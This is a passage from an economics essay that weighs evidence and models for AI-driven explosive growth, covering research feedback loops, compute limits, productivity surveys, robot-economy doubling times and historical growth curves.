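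Suppose, for example, that training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold gain. Making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5, and no further improvement can bring the overall gain above twofold. Physical limits also cap gains. If a program already uses a chip at half its theoretical speed, better programming can at most double the program's speed. The early part of such a temporary spurt could look just like the start of a lasting acceleration.

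An acceleration in AI's narrow research skills also need not spread to the broad abilities that customers pay for. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, broad abilities accelerate only if the sum of two numbers is greater than 1. The first is the strength of the research loop. The second is the percentage change in how strongly algorithms affect broad abilities when algorithms improve by 1%.

Suppose that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the flow of further improvements by 1.2% and weakens the effect of algorithms on broad abilities by 0.3%. Algorithms then improve faster and faster, because 1.2 is above 1. Broad abilities keep growing but don't accelerate, because $1.2 - 0.3 = 0.9$ is below 1. This could happen if coding and mathematics provide endless problems with checkable answers, while progress in a field such as biology depends on slow experiments.

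Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. But an AI system that is good only at optimising algorithms might discover an algorithm that learns from very little data, which would remove the main obstacle to broad progress.

### Whether experiments need ever more chips

AI research uses a lot of chips, even though the software loop is supposed to work when chips are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and unreleased models.

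In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate how well researchers can substitute for this compute. They examined how companies respond to changes in the relative price of the two, but their results were inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way.

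Suppose a developer has enough chips to run 1,000 experiments a year, and its algorithms become ten times as efficient. If experiments at the old scale are still informative, it can now run 10,000 a year. But if experiments are informative only when they are close in scale to the newest models, each one must also become ten times larger, and the developer can still run only 1,000 a year, no matter how many AI researchers it has.

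Researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, and AI might get better at this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to learn more about how much compute limits research: ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling staff alone helped nearly as much as doubling both, experimental compute would not be much of a bottleneck.

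Slow growth in training compute causes a separate problem. Some algorithms pay off only in very large models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite strong evidence that past algorithmic progress has been of this kind. In an extreme version of their model, capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $T$ is training compute. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, better algorithms add nothing until developers get more compute. The third link in the loop would then fall from 6.5 to zero when chip growth stopped, which is when the slow branch would need it most.

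The past bias toward algorithms that work well at large scale may reflect what developers wanted rather than what is possible. Developers have been scaling up for years, so they had every reason to look for such algorithms. With a fixed stock of chips, they would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers do today. But a chip shortage would then force AI researchers into a kind of research with a much shorter record, and the estimated returns might not apply to it.

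### When revenue adds to the loop

The 0.6 holds compute fixed. Cunningham and colleagues add two terms for the economic loop, because money from better AI can buy compute both for training and for research. (Another route, through paying for more data, would add to the first term.) Let $b$ be the percentage rise in a developer's budget for each extra index point, and suppose that two thirds of research spending goes to compute. Their condition then becomes approximately

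$$0.6 + 6.5\,b + 4.3\,b > 1$$

A budget increase of just under 4% per index point would be enough to bring the sum above one. If algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows fourfold, models gain about 16 index points a year, and revenue that triples annually rises by 7% per point. Some of that growth has other causes, such as customers learning to use AI, but the sum would still exceed one if a little more than half of it came from better models.

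The calculation also depends heavily on the supply of chips, because it assumes that 1% more money buys 1% more compute. If chip factories were full and 1% more money bought only 0.2% more compute, the budget would have to rise by about 18% per point. The two loops together could therefore sustain an acceleration in the 2020s but not once chips became scarce, even if AI and its customers stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues don't calibrate this version, partly because the economic loop is slower.

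### If AI did all of the research

The figures so far describe AI that helps human researchers. Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, model what would happen if AI replaced human researchers. They use the Jones equation and assume that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to the quality of the software. Acceleration then requires only that $r$ be greater than one.

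The estimates of $r$ come from earlier work on three areas of AI research and range from 1.2 to 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and the 90% intervals for two of the three areas extend below one. Averaging the three gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, for an $r$ of about 1.39. At that value, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

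The table repeats the calculation with other values.

| Returns to research $r$ | $\lambda$ | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Software improvement by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.4 | 11 months | 32-fold |
| 1.39 | 1.4 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.39 | 0.7 | 2.7 years | 135,000-fold |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.3 years | 19,000-fold |
| 1.05 | 1.4 | 7.5 years | a quadrillion-fold |

The last column matters as much as the dates, because at an $r$ of 1.05, software would have to improve so much that it would probably reach some limit long before progress was ten times as fast. The third row is also important, because a $\lambda$ of 1.4 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress more than twice as fast. Chan and colleagues themselves mention duplicated work as a reason to expect less than that. Halving $\lambda$ while keeping $r$ the same nearly doubles the time needed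 to reach the tenfold speed and greatly increases the software improvement required.

The number of AI researchers is unlikely to be the problem. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. A model uses about half a million tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million, provided that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. But running that many would use all the computing power that now serves customers, and a company that depends on revenue could devote only part of it to research.

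The calculation ignores shortages of compute and data, as well as the time that large training runs take. A run can last three months or more. At ten times today's pace, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now, so developers would have to keep improving existing models instead of waiting for new ones. The estimates of $r$ also come from years in which compute grew quickly. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have been possible only because of the extra chips, in which case $r$ would be lower when the supply of chips grows more slowly. But $r$ could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and a few exceptionally capable AI researchers might achieve more than a very large number of mediocre ones.

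## What AI has done to output so far, and how much work is within its reach

Faster AI research strengthens the wider economic loop only if the firms that buy AI produce more with it, and most don't think they do yet. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of the executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment.

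The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about 0.5% a year. American executives expect 2.25%, or about 0.7% a year. These forecasts lie between two economic estimates that Yotzov and colleagues cite. Acemoglu expects AI to add at most 0.66% to US productivity over a decade, while Briggs and Kodnani think generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year. I trust the executives more about the past than about the future, because they know their own firms but have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in 2028.

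### Many users, little use

Surveys disagree widely about how many firms use AI. McKinsey found that 88% of organisations used it in at least one part of their business in 2025, while the US Census Bureau put the share of American businesses at 18% that December. The Census Bureau asks whether a firm has used AI in the last two weeks, and most of the firms it counts are small ones, which use AI less. The upward trend in its survey is clearer than the level, since the share was 5% in February 2024.

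None of these figures measures how much work AI does. More than two thirds of the executives in the four-country survey use AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what they achieved in that time, their weekly output would rise by less than 4%. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 734 executives, also describe adoption as widespread but shallow, consisting mostly of paid subscriptions. Firms bought new equipment to go with earlier technologies, but the typical firm has bought little to go with AI.

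That last finding is weaker evidence against automation than it may seem. A firm that subscribes to AI rents machines in a cloud company's data centre, so the equipment appears in the cloud company's accounts, not the firm's.

### More code than finished software

Programmers have used AI more heavily than almost anyone else. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

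| Stage of the work | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Files changed | 3.9-fold |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3-fold |

The gains shrink at each stage because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when to release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows.

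A simplified version with a single human stage shows how strong this limit is. It assumes that writing code and the remaining human work are equally important, and that people do the same amount of the remaining work as before. With an elasticity of 0.25, even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. If developers could move all the time they saved into review and release, output could reach at most 2.5 times its original level. Some of the missing gain may therefore come as teams reorganise, even if AI doesn't improve.

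The number of releases may also understate the gain, because one release can contain more features than before. But usage data give little reason to think the gain is much larger. The number of new apps has risen in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, yet total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined. A growing share of new apps find almost no users.

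People have limited time for apps, so usage could stay flat even if the apps got better. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI could be saving a lot of money. Still, it is the most direct measurement of weak links in the field where AI is most advanced, and it supports the economists who expect large gains on single tasks to produce much smaller gains in output.

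### What the construction boom adds to GDP

National productivity figures show no clear effect either. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, compares three groups of industries, sorted by how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, such as information and finance, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady over time, so it is hard to attribute the faster growth to a technology that spread only after 2022.

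The effect may also be hard to measure. Statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so if a law firm uses AI to do the same work and halves its fees, the statistics may record a fall in output. Soto and colleagues add that productivity gains from earlier general-purpose technologies lagged investment by years. They consider the evidence consistent with a "buildout phase".

Data centre construction is also raising GDP, which counts the building work as it happens, whether or not anyone ever uses the finished building. Suppose annual spending on data centres in a $30 trillion economy rises from $100 billion to $200 billion, and then to $300 billion the next year. Each increase adds about a third of a percentage point to that year's growth. If spending then stays at $300 billion, it adds nothing more to growth, and if it falls back to $200 billion, it subtracts about a third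 of a point. For AI growth to fund itself, the finished data centres have to help customers produce more, so that the extra output can pay for the next ones.

US spending on AI data centres and their equipment was about 0.8% of GDP in early 2026 (Juniewicz, 2026, *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*). Reaching that level from almost nothing in about three years would have added a little under 0.3 percentage points a year to GDP growth, before subtracting imports.

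Estimates of AI investment's share of US growth in 2025 ranged from 92% to about zero, mainly because they counted imports differently. About three quarters of the cost of a data centre is computer equipment, much of it from Asia, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. If all the computer equipment in a $50 billion data centre is imported, the project adds only $12.5 billion to US GDP.

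| Source | Contribution of AI investment to US growth in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | "basically zero" |
| Capital Economics | about 0.3 points |
| Morningstar | 0.4 points |

The second figure comes from CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* and the third from Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026). All three figures are about building AI, so they don't measure how productive AI makes its users.

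US economic growth picked up in the third quarter of 2026. HeadTopics' *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正* (2026) reports a revised annual rate of 4.3%, the highest in three years. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026), which covered the first estimate, reports that investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%.

Growth of 4.3% is about what Sevilla and Edelman expect AI to make possible by 2030, but this quarter is poor evidence that they were right. Growth was 2.2% in the previous quarter, and consumer spending contributed a lot to the increase. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* calculates that total wages, adjusted for inflation, rose only 0.6% over the year, and attributes much of the extra spending to richer households whose shares had gained value.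 Those share prices depend partly on the profits investors expect from AI. A loss of investor confidence could therefore reduce both construction and consumption, even if AI worked as well as before.

Some headlines instead understate AI's contribution to growth. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* cites a calculation that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US GDP growth in the third quarter. But the same equipment also counts as investment, which adds to GDP, so the two entries largely cancel out.

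A boom can also take workers and materials from other industries. The National Memo notes that construction of business buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that computer prices, which had dropped for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1%. In an economy where the loop has closed, AI would be adding to the resources that industries share.

The clearest sign of that would be productivity that keeps rising after AI investment has stopped growing. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening productivity gap between the industries most and least exposed to AI, which could give an earlier sign.

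### How much work needs only a computer

The small effects so far do not show how large AI's effect could eventually be. One way to estimate that is by how much work AI could do without a body. Epoch AI had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and found that people could do 34% of them remotely, with only a computer and an internet connection. In Epoch AI's conversation, Sevilla puts remote work at about 30% of Americans' working time.

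These tasks are spread across most occupations. Only 13% of occupations have only remote tasks among their top five, so automating remote work would change many more jobs than it would eliminate. Dingel and Neiman earlier found that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home, but they were estimating what would be possible in a pandemic, when customers accept a lower standard. Those jobs accounted for 46% of all wages, so they paid about 45% more than other jobs on average. The work within AI's reach would therefore be a larger part of the economy if measured by pay instead of time.

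Sevilla thinks automating this 30% over a decade could bring growth of up to 10% a year, but his own rule of thumb gives about 5%. Under that rule, each extra point of growth requires AI to take over about 1% of tasks that year, so automating 3% a year would add three points to trend growth of 2%.

The fixed-proportions calculation gives almost the same result. If digital workers did 30% of all work for free and everyone they displaced moved to the other 70%, output would rise by 43%, or 3.6% a year over the decade. The gain is larger if remote work can partly replace other work.

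| Elasticity of substitution | Total rise in output | Added growth over ten years | Growth including a 2% trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 3.6% a year | 5.7% a year |
| 0.25 | 61% | 4.9% a year | 7.0% a year |
| 0.5 | 104% | 7.4% a year | 9.5% a year |
| 0.6 | 144% | 9.3% a year | 11.5% a year |

Growth of 10% for a decade therefore requires an elasticity of about 0.53 if nothing else changes. That is within the 0.4 to 0.7 that some recent studies give for capital and labour, but well above the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. Faster automation could raise growth to 10% even with fixed proportions, but it would use up the 43% in less than five years.

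The table also assumes that firms add enough buildings and equipment for the displaced workers. With only today's capital, the gain in the first row would be about 27%. Investment could raise growth above the table's figures only if capital grew faster than output. Each extra point of output growth would take about three points of capital growth.

New ideas could contribute more. Edelman guesses that a thousandfold increase in the number of researchers might produce about three years of progress in one, averaged across fields. US productivity has grown by about 1.2% a year, so tripling that rate would add about 2.4 percentage points. Growth would then reach about 8% with fixed proportions, and over 9% with an elasticity of 0.25. Sevilla's 10% seems possible to me, but it would require either easier substitution than Demirer and colleagues found in software or a large research boom at the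 same time. Growth would slow after the decade unless the research boom continued or AI had begun to do physical work.

### Whether remote work can replace the rest

Epoch AI's essay is much more optimistic about substitution. It treats an elasticity of 0.5 as a pessimistic lower bound, based on how poorly other goods replace food, and considers values as high as 10. Automating remote work would roughly double US GDP at an elasticity of 0.5 and increase it more than tenfold at 10. Over a decade, a more than tenfold increase would mean growth of more than 25% a year.

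The case for a high elasticity comes partly from the pandemic. About a third of American workers moved to remote work in 2020, but GDP fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and part of that fall came from people who stopped working altogether. Fitting the essay's model to these data gives an elasticity of 12.9, though the essay says to take this estimate with great caution.

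I don't think we can learn much from the pandemic about how well remote work can substitute for in-person work. An accountant who works from home is still doing the accounts, so the pandemic showed that many office tasks didn't need an office, not that more accounting could make up for fewer nurses or builders. Epoch AI acknowledges a similar explanation, but replies that remote work would then be a larger share of all work, so automating it would still have a big effect. That is true, but if the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is low, the effect is a large one-time gain. A high elasticity would let output keep rising as companies add digital workers.

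The essay also uses estimates of how well workers with and without a college education can replace each other. A review of 682 such estimates found that most lie between 1 and 3, but that the true value may be closer to 4 because researchers tend to publish lower estimates. However, education is an imperfect guide to who can work remotely, since many people without degrees do and surgeons can't operate from home. The estimates also compare two groups of humans, who can often do some of each other's tasks.

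The elasticity also determines how much a chip shortage would matter. The table applies the essay's production function to different numbers of human and digital remote workers, using the essay's assumption that half of the displaced people find other work.

| Remote workers compared with today | Output if the elasticity is 0.5 | Output if it is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8-fold | 4-fold |
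| 100 times as many | 1.9-fold | 31-fold |
| 1,000 times as many | 1.9-fold | about 300-fold |

If the elasticity is low, nearly all of the gain comes with the first tenfold increase, and slow growth in chips after 2030 would reduce it only slightly. If the elasticity is high, the gain depends almost entirely on how many digital workers the chips can run, and the largest increase would require tens of billions of them. Explosive growth from remote work alone therefore requires both easy substitution and an enormous supply of chips.

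### Robots and the step from 10% to 30%

Growth of 30% a year for a decade would multiply output almost 14-fold. With 30% of tasks automated and trend growth of 2%, this would require an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.85. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating remote work could sustain 30% growth for only about three years. For most plausible elasticities, lasting explosive growth would therefore need machines that do physical work.

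Current robots are far from this. In the Epoch AI conversation, the estimated price of a humanoid robot is between $100,000 and $1 million, and the robot is worse than a person at most jobs. With 5% annual interest and a five-year lifespan, it would cost about $25,000 to $250,000 a year. A robot could work two or three shifts a day, so if it matched a human worker, it would be a bargain at the lower price. At the upper price, it would still be too expensive for most jobs.

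How fast growth could become depends on the doubling time of the robot economy, meaning how long a stock of robots and factories takes to produce a second stock of the same size. Let $q$ be the yearly output from each dollar of robots and equipment, $s$ the share of that output that goes into more of them, and $\delta$ the share that wears out. The stock doubles in

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1 + sq - \delta)}$$

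years. This is the AK model again, with robots as the capital.

Suppose a $100,000 robot needs another $200,000 of factories, tools and power supply, and together they produce $150,000 of goods a year after the cost of materials. If owners reinvest half of that in new robots and equipment, they add 25% to the stock each year. About 10% of the stock wears out, so it grows by 15%. The table, whose figures are all invented, also shows what happens if owners reinvest everything or the equipment becomes cheaper.

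| Cost per robot, with equipment | Share reinvested | Growth of the stock | Doubling time | Time from 1 million to 100 million robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 50% | 15% a year | 5.0 years | 33 years |
| $300,000 | 100% | 40% a year | 2.1 years | 14 years |
| $150,000 | 50% | 40% a year | 2.1 years | 14 years |
| $150,000 | 100% | 90% a year | 1.1 years | 7 years |

Halving the cost has the same effect on growth as doubling reinvestment. Each doubling of the number of robots adds much more to the economy than the one before. A million of these robots would produce $150 billion a year, about 0.5% of US GDP, so 40% annual growth in their number would add only 0.2 percentage points to economic growth. At 100 million robots, the same growth rate would add about 13 points if the rest of the economy stayed as it is now.

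Published work on AI and growth implies very different doubling times. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate growth of about 7% a year, a doubling time of about ten years, if every digital worker needs an industrial robot. In Sevilla and Edelman's sketch, spending on robots rises from $100 billion to $10 trillion in about three years, doubling every five or six months.

The robots could not finance growth that fast by themselves, even in the last row of the table. The rest of the economy would have to pay for it, which could happen once if investors were convinced. After that, growth would depend on how quickly the robots could build more robots. Forethought's researchers give automated chip production an 80% chance of sustaining an acceleration, but their estimate covers only whether each doubling would be shorter than the last, not how long the first would take.

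### How quickly factories can learn

Sevilla expects manufacturing to be the main obstacle. He argues that AI software could probably control the robots, but that matching the productive capacity of billions of people would take billions of machines. Companies also improve a machine by building it, watching how people use it and building a better version, and each round takes time.

Edelman is more hopeful, for two reasons. One is that, with AI guidance, people could do much of the work that robots can't do yet. A phone camera or headset would let AI watch an untrained worker, explain each step and point out mistakes. Factories could then hire from a much larger pool of people for jobs that now take years of training, which would raise output before robots arrived. For example, if AI guidance made people 20% more productive at the physical tasks left to them, the 43% gain from automating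 remote work would become 71%.

Sevilla thinks moving people into robot manufacturing might raise production by about 50%, and probably not much more, because the extra workers would have to share the existing machines. A 50% gain is a little more than half a doubling, so with a doubling time of 2.1 years, it would bring every later milestone forward by about 15 months. Building more machines would still take up most of the time needed to reach those milestones.

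Edelman's other reason is that AI could run many experiments at once. If each experiment yields a few bits of information, she says, running a million in parallel is like going through design rounds six or seven times faster. For example, if engineers choose the best of eight designs in each round, they have searched about two million combinations after seven rounds. A company that could build and test a million combinations at once would learn nearly as much in a single round. Edelman thinks this might cost tens of billions of dollars, which AI companies could afford if they earned hundreds of billions a year.

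By the same arithmetic, the returns to further experiments fall quickly. A billion parallel experiments would replace about ten rounds, so a thousandfold increase in cost would save only three or four more. The method also requires engineers to know in advance which designs to try, but the results of one round often suggest what to test in the next. Some tests also take a fixed amount of time. A company checking whether a robot's joints last for five years of factory work can run them faster or under heavier loads, but this can miss faults that appear only in ordinary use.

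Parallel experiments should therefore shorten the early stages of robot design more than the later ones, when companies have to make a working design reliable and cheap enough to produce by the million. The doubling time depends mostly on those later stages. Edelman's approach would help most if robots could build other robots early on. She suggests that 100,000 of them might be enough to speed up their own production noticeably, long before they made up a measurable share of the workforce.

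## What the history of economic growth suggests

If robots could build more robots, the workforce would grow with output. For most of history the human workforce also grew with output, because people who produced more food could raise more children. Growth sped up over the long run. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reports that world output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30% a year within a few decades.

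Growth in the richest countries has shown no sign of accelerating since the late nineteenth century. US income per person, for example, has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. History can therefore support either a slowdown or an acceleration in AI growth, depending on how far back one looks and why the earlier acceleration stopped.

### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) explains the long acceleration with two assumptions. The first is that technology improves in proportion to the number of people, because each person has the same chance of inventing something and everyone can use an invention once it exists. The second is that technology limits the population. Better farming raises incomes for a while, but families then grow until income per person is back where it started.

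Let $P$ be population, $A$ technology, $g$ the inventiveness of each person and $\ell$ the share of output that goes to land:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = gP, \qquad \frac{\dot{P}}{P} = \frac{1}{\ell}\cdot\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \frac{g}{\ell}\,P$$

If land's share of output is a third, 1% better technology eventually supports 3% more people. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size, so a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

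Kremer tests this on estimates of world population going back a million years. In one version, each additional billion people adds about 0.52 percentage points to yearly growth. The last column of the table applies that figure to some of the data.

| Year | Population | Yearly growth that followed | Growth implied by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 BCE | 50 million | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| 1 CE | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
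| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% | 0.32% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The rule works well from 1700 to 1900 but badly in antiquity, when growth slowed for centuries while the population rose. It also can't hold for long. Under the rule, a population of one billion would double in 95 years, then in 48, then in 24, and would become infinite after about 190 years. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a similar curve and predicted, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by about half.

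Kremer also compares regions that were isolated from one another, a test that does not depend on the shape of a curve. Around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. Larger regions had more people, so they should have invented more. By 1500 the Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. The probability of five regions landing in this order by chance is 1 in 120. But Davidson points out that Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate, and with only five regions, one such advantage could explain much of the ranking.

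### A curve that reaches infinity in 2047

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fits a curve to world output instead of population. The data run from 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people living on about $400 a year each produced $1.6 billion, to 2019, when output was $73.6 trillion (both in 1990 dollars). Without the random part, the equation is approximately

$$\frac{\dot{Y}}{Y} = sY^{B}$$

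Growth is exponential if $B$ is zero and superexponential if $B$ is positive. In a reply to a critic of this work, Roodman estimates $B$ at about 0.55, which means the growth rate rises by 46% whenever output doubles.

Roodman then adds random shocks, such as a plague or a lucky invention, that change the size of the economy and so its growth in every later year. When Roodman simulates history from 10,000 BCE, output reaches infinity by 3000 BCE on one path and still has not by 5000 CE on others. In simulations that start from actual output in 2019, the median path reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

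Actual output mostly stays close to the middle of the simulated paths. Roodman also fits the curve only to data from before a given year and checks whether it predicts what came next. In this test, however, output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high, so the industrial revolution was more abrupt than the curve predicts.

Since about 1960, growth has been slower than the curve predicts. According to Davidson, output in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 fell between the 20th and 30th percentiles of the model's predictions from earlier data. If the model were correct, the chance of four readings in a row below the 30th percentile would be less than 1%. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because the run stands out only in hindsight. The mismatch is larger for rich countries. When Roodman fitted the model to French income per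 person, every observation after 1870 was below the median prediction.

Curves of this kind typically imply that the world economy should already be growing by about 7% a year, roughly twice its actual pace. Davidson's version, which starts from actual recent growth, delays explosive growth by about 40 years. Roodman's median date for the first year of 30% growth is 2043, so the same delay would move it to the 2080s.

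Roodman does not expect infinite output either, because inventions take time to spread. In one of his simulations the economy also uses up its natural resources, and explosive growth turns into a collapse. He takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that growth is unstable, which could mean a boom, a crash or both.

### Why the acceleration stopped

Kremer's model predicts that population growth will eventually slow. People can have only so many children, so once technology improves quickly enough, the population can't keep up and income per person rises. Beyond some level of income, parents have fewer children. Higher wages mean that parents give up more income for the time they spend raising a child, and they may also spend more on educating each one.

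Fertility in today's rich countries began to fall around 1880. Extra output then made people richer but no longer increased the population, which broke the feedback loop between population and output.

The condition for accelerating growth, $a + r > 1$, shows how much this could matter. When output can support more people as well as more machines, only land is fixed, so $a$ is one minus land's share. If that share is 10%, and $r$ has its modern value of 0.32, the sum is 1.22. Once extra output brings only more machines, the sum falls to today's value of about 0.65. (If land's share was as high as a third, which Kremer considers generous, the earlier sum would have been 0.99. So it isn't certain that the old loop was strong enough, though the modern $r$ may not apply to farming societies.)

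AI that could do people's work would restore the link between output and the size of the workforce, since its owners could spend output on more AI. This feedback loop would also be faster than the earlier one, which ran through population growth. World population never grew by much more than 2% a year, while the stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. Davidson argues that if growth was superexponential when output last determined the size of the workforce, we should expect it to be superexponential again.

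Growth may also have stopped accelerating because new ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century, in which case AI workers would face the same problem. Davidson doubts that this was the main cause, because in several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating through the century if population had still responded to output. He thinks there is about a 75% chance that growth in the human population ultimately explains the steady growth in incomes since the acceleration ended.

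If steady growth depended on a growing population, as that explanation holds, it should slow down as population growth does. Without AI that replaces workers, growth in the slow branch could therefore fall below the familiar 2% a year.

### What the ancient data can support

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, finds very little evidence that growth was accelerating long before the industrial revolution. A single transition to faster growth over a few centuries fits the record at least as well as a long acceleration. Most of the early data are extremely unreliable. As far as Garfinkel can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

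Kremer took most of his data from a 1978 atlas. Guinnane's *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* similarly concludes that the atlas's figures before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries.

Estimates of early incomes are no firmer. Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* describes how researchers arrived at an income per person of about $700 in 1 CE. They estimated that people consumed the equivalent of 680 kg of wheat a year, compared with 390 kg for bare subsistence, then valued subsistence at $400 and scaled that up in proportion.

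Estimates of world output in early periods are largely population multiplied by a guess at output per person. The economist Brad De Long filled gaps in the output data by working backwards from population growth, as Hanson (2000) describes. Roodman's fit to output therefore does not independently confirm Kremer's fit to population.

The forecast of explosive growth doesn't depend on the oldest data. When Davidson refitted Roodman's model to shorter periods, the probability of explosive growth by 2100 stayed above 50% as long as the data began in 1300 or earlier. However, any such curve will eventually predict an explosion if growth was higher at the end of the period than at the beginning, so this result doesn't show that the curve has the right shape.

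Roodman has since accepted that growth may have accelerated in a few bursts, possibly all of them in the past. That would not rule out another burst. Hanson describes history as a series of ever faster growth modes, and he extrapolated from the few known cases to a next mode in which the economy doubles within days or weeks. That figure deserves even less trust than Roodman's date because it rests on so few cases.

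Growth rates have risen enormously over history. Anyone in 1750 who ruled out 3% growth because nobody had seen it would have been wrong, so the lack of any precedent for 30% is a weak argument against it. We can't tell from the data whether the rise was smooth, and without a smooth rise there is little reason to take the 2047 projection seriously. The case for a new acceleration has to rest mainly on the mechanism and on whether AI can replace workers.

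### If AI is one more technology

Between 1870 and 2016, US income per person rose about 14-fold. In Jones's business-as-usual scenario, AI only helps to keep that trend going, as electricity, engines and computers did.

Growth from AI may only replace growth from older sources. Davidson cites an estimate that 20–40% of the growth in US output per person over about 60 years came from better use of people's talents, as women entered the workforce and Black Americans gained access to professions that had excluded them. That is roughly 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points a year, and such gains can't continue forever. The executives in the four-country survey expect AI to add about 0.5 points a year to productivity. If they are right and the older gains run out, growth statistics could hardly change even if AI transforms many offices.

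Davidson also discusses seven tests by the economist William Nordhaus, which look for early signs of an acceleration in US data such as wages, productivity and capital's share of income. Five found no trend towards an acceleration, and the other two suggested it would not come until around 2100. But the data end in about 2014, before the current AI boom.

Another objection at the time was that no important sector was growing by close to 30% a year. That objection is much weaker now that AI companies' revenue has grown several-fold a year. But small industries often grow that fast without changing the whole economy. According to a comment in the discussion of Garfinkel's paper, an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two could add about five percentage points to growth by the time it makes up a tenth of output. AI developers' revenue is only about a thousandth of world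 output, so it would need between six and seven more doublings to reach a tenth, and GDP growth could look normal for most of that time.

### Railways and fibre-optic cables

Edelman compares AI investors with those who paid for Britain's railways and the early internet. In both of those cases, investment collapsed while the technology was still spreading. The comparison may provide a rough test of the scenario in which AI growth slows down. The figures below are approximate.

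British railway investment rose to about 7% of GDP in 1847. Many investors had paid only a deposit on their shares and owed the rest in instalments, which fell due as poor harvests and a financial crisis made money scarce. Railway profits were also lower than expected. Share prices fell by about two thirds between 1845 and 1850, and companies abandoned many planned lines. Yet the network in Great Britain grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to 6,000 in 1850 and 9,000 in 1860.

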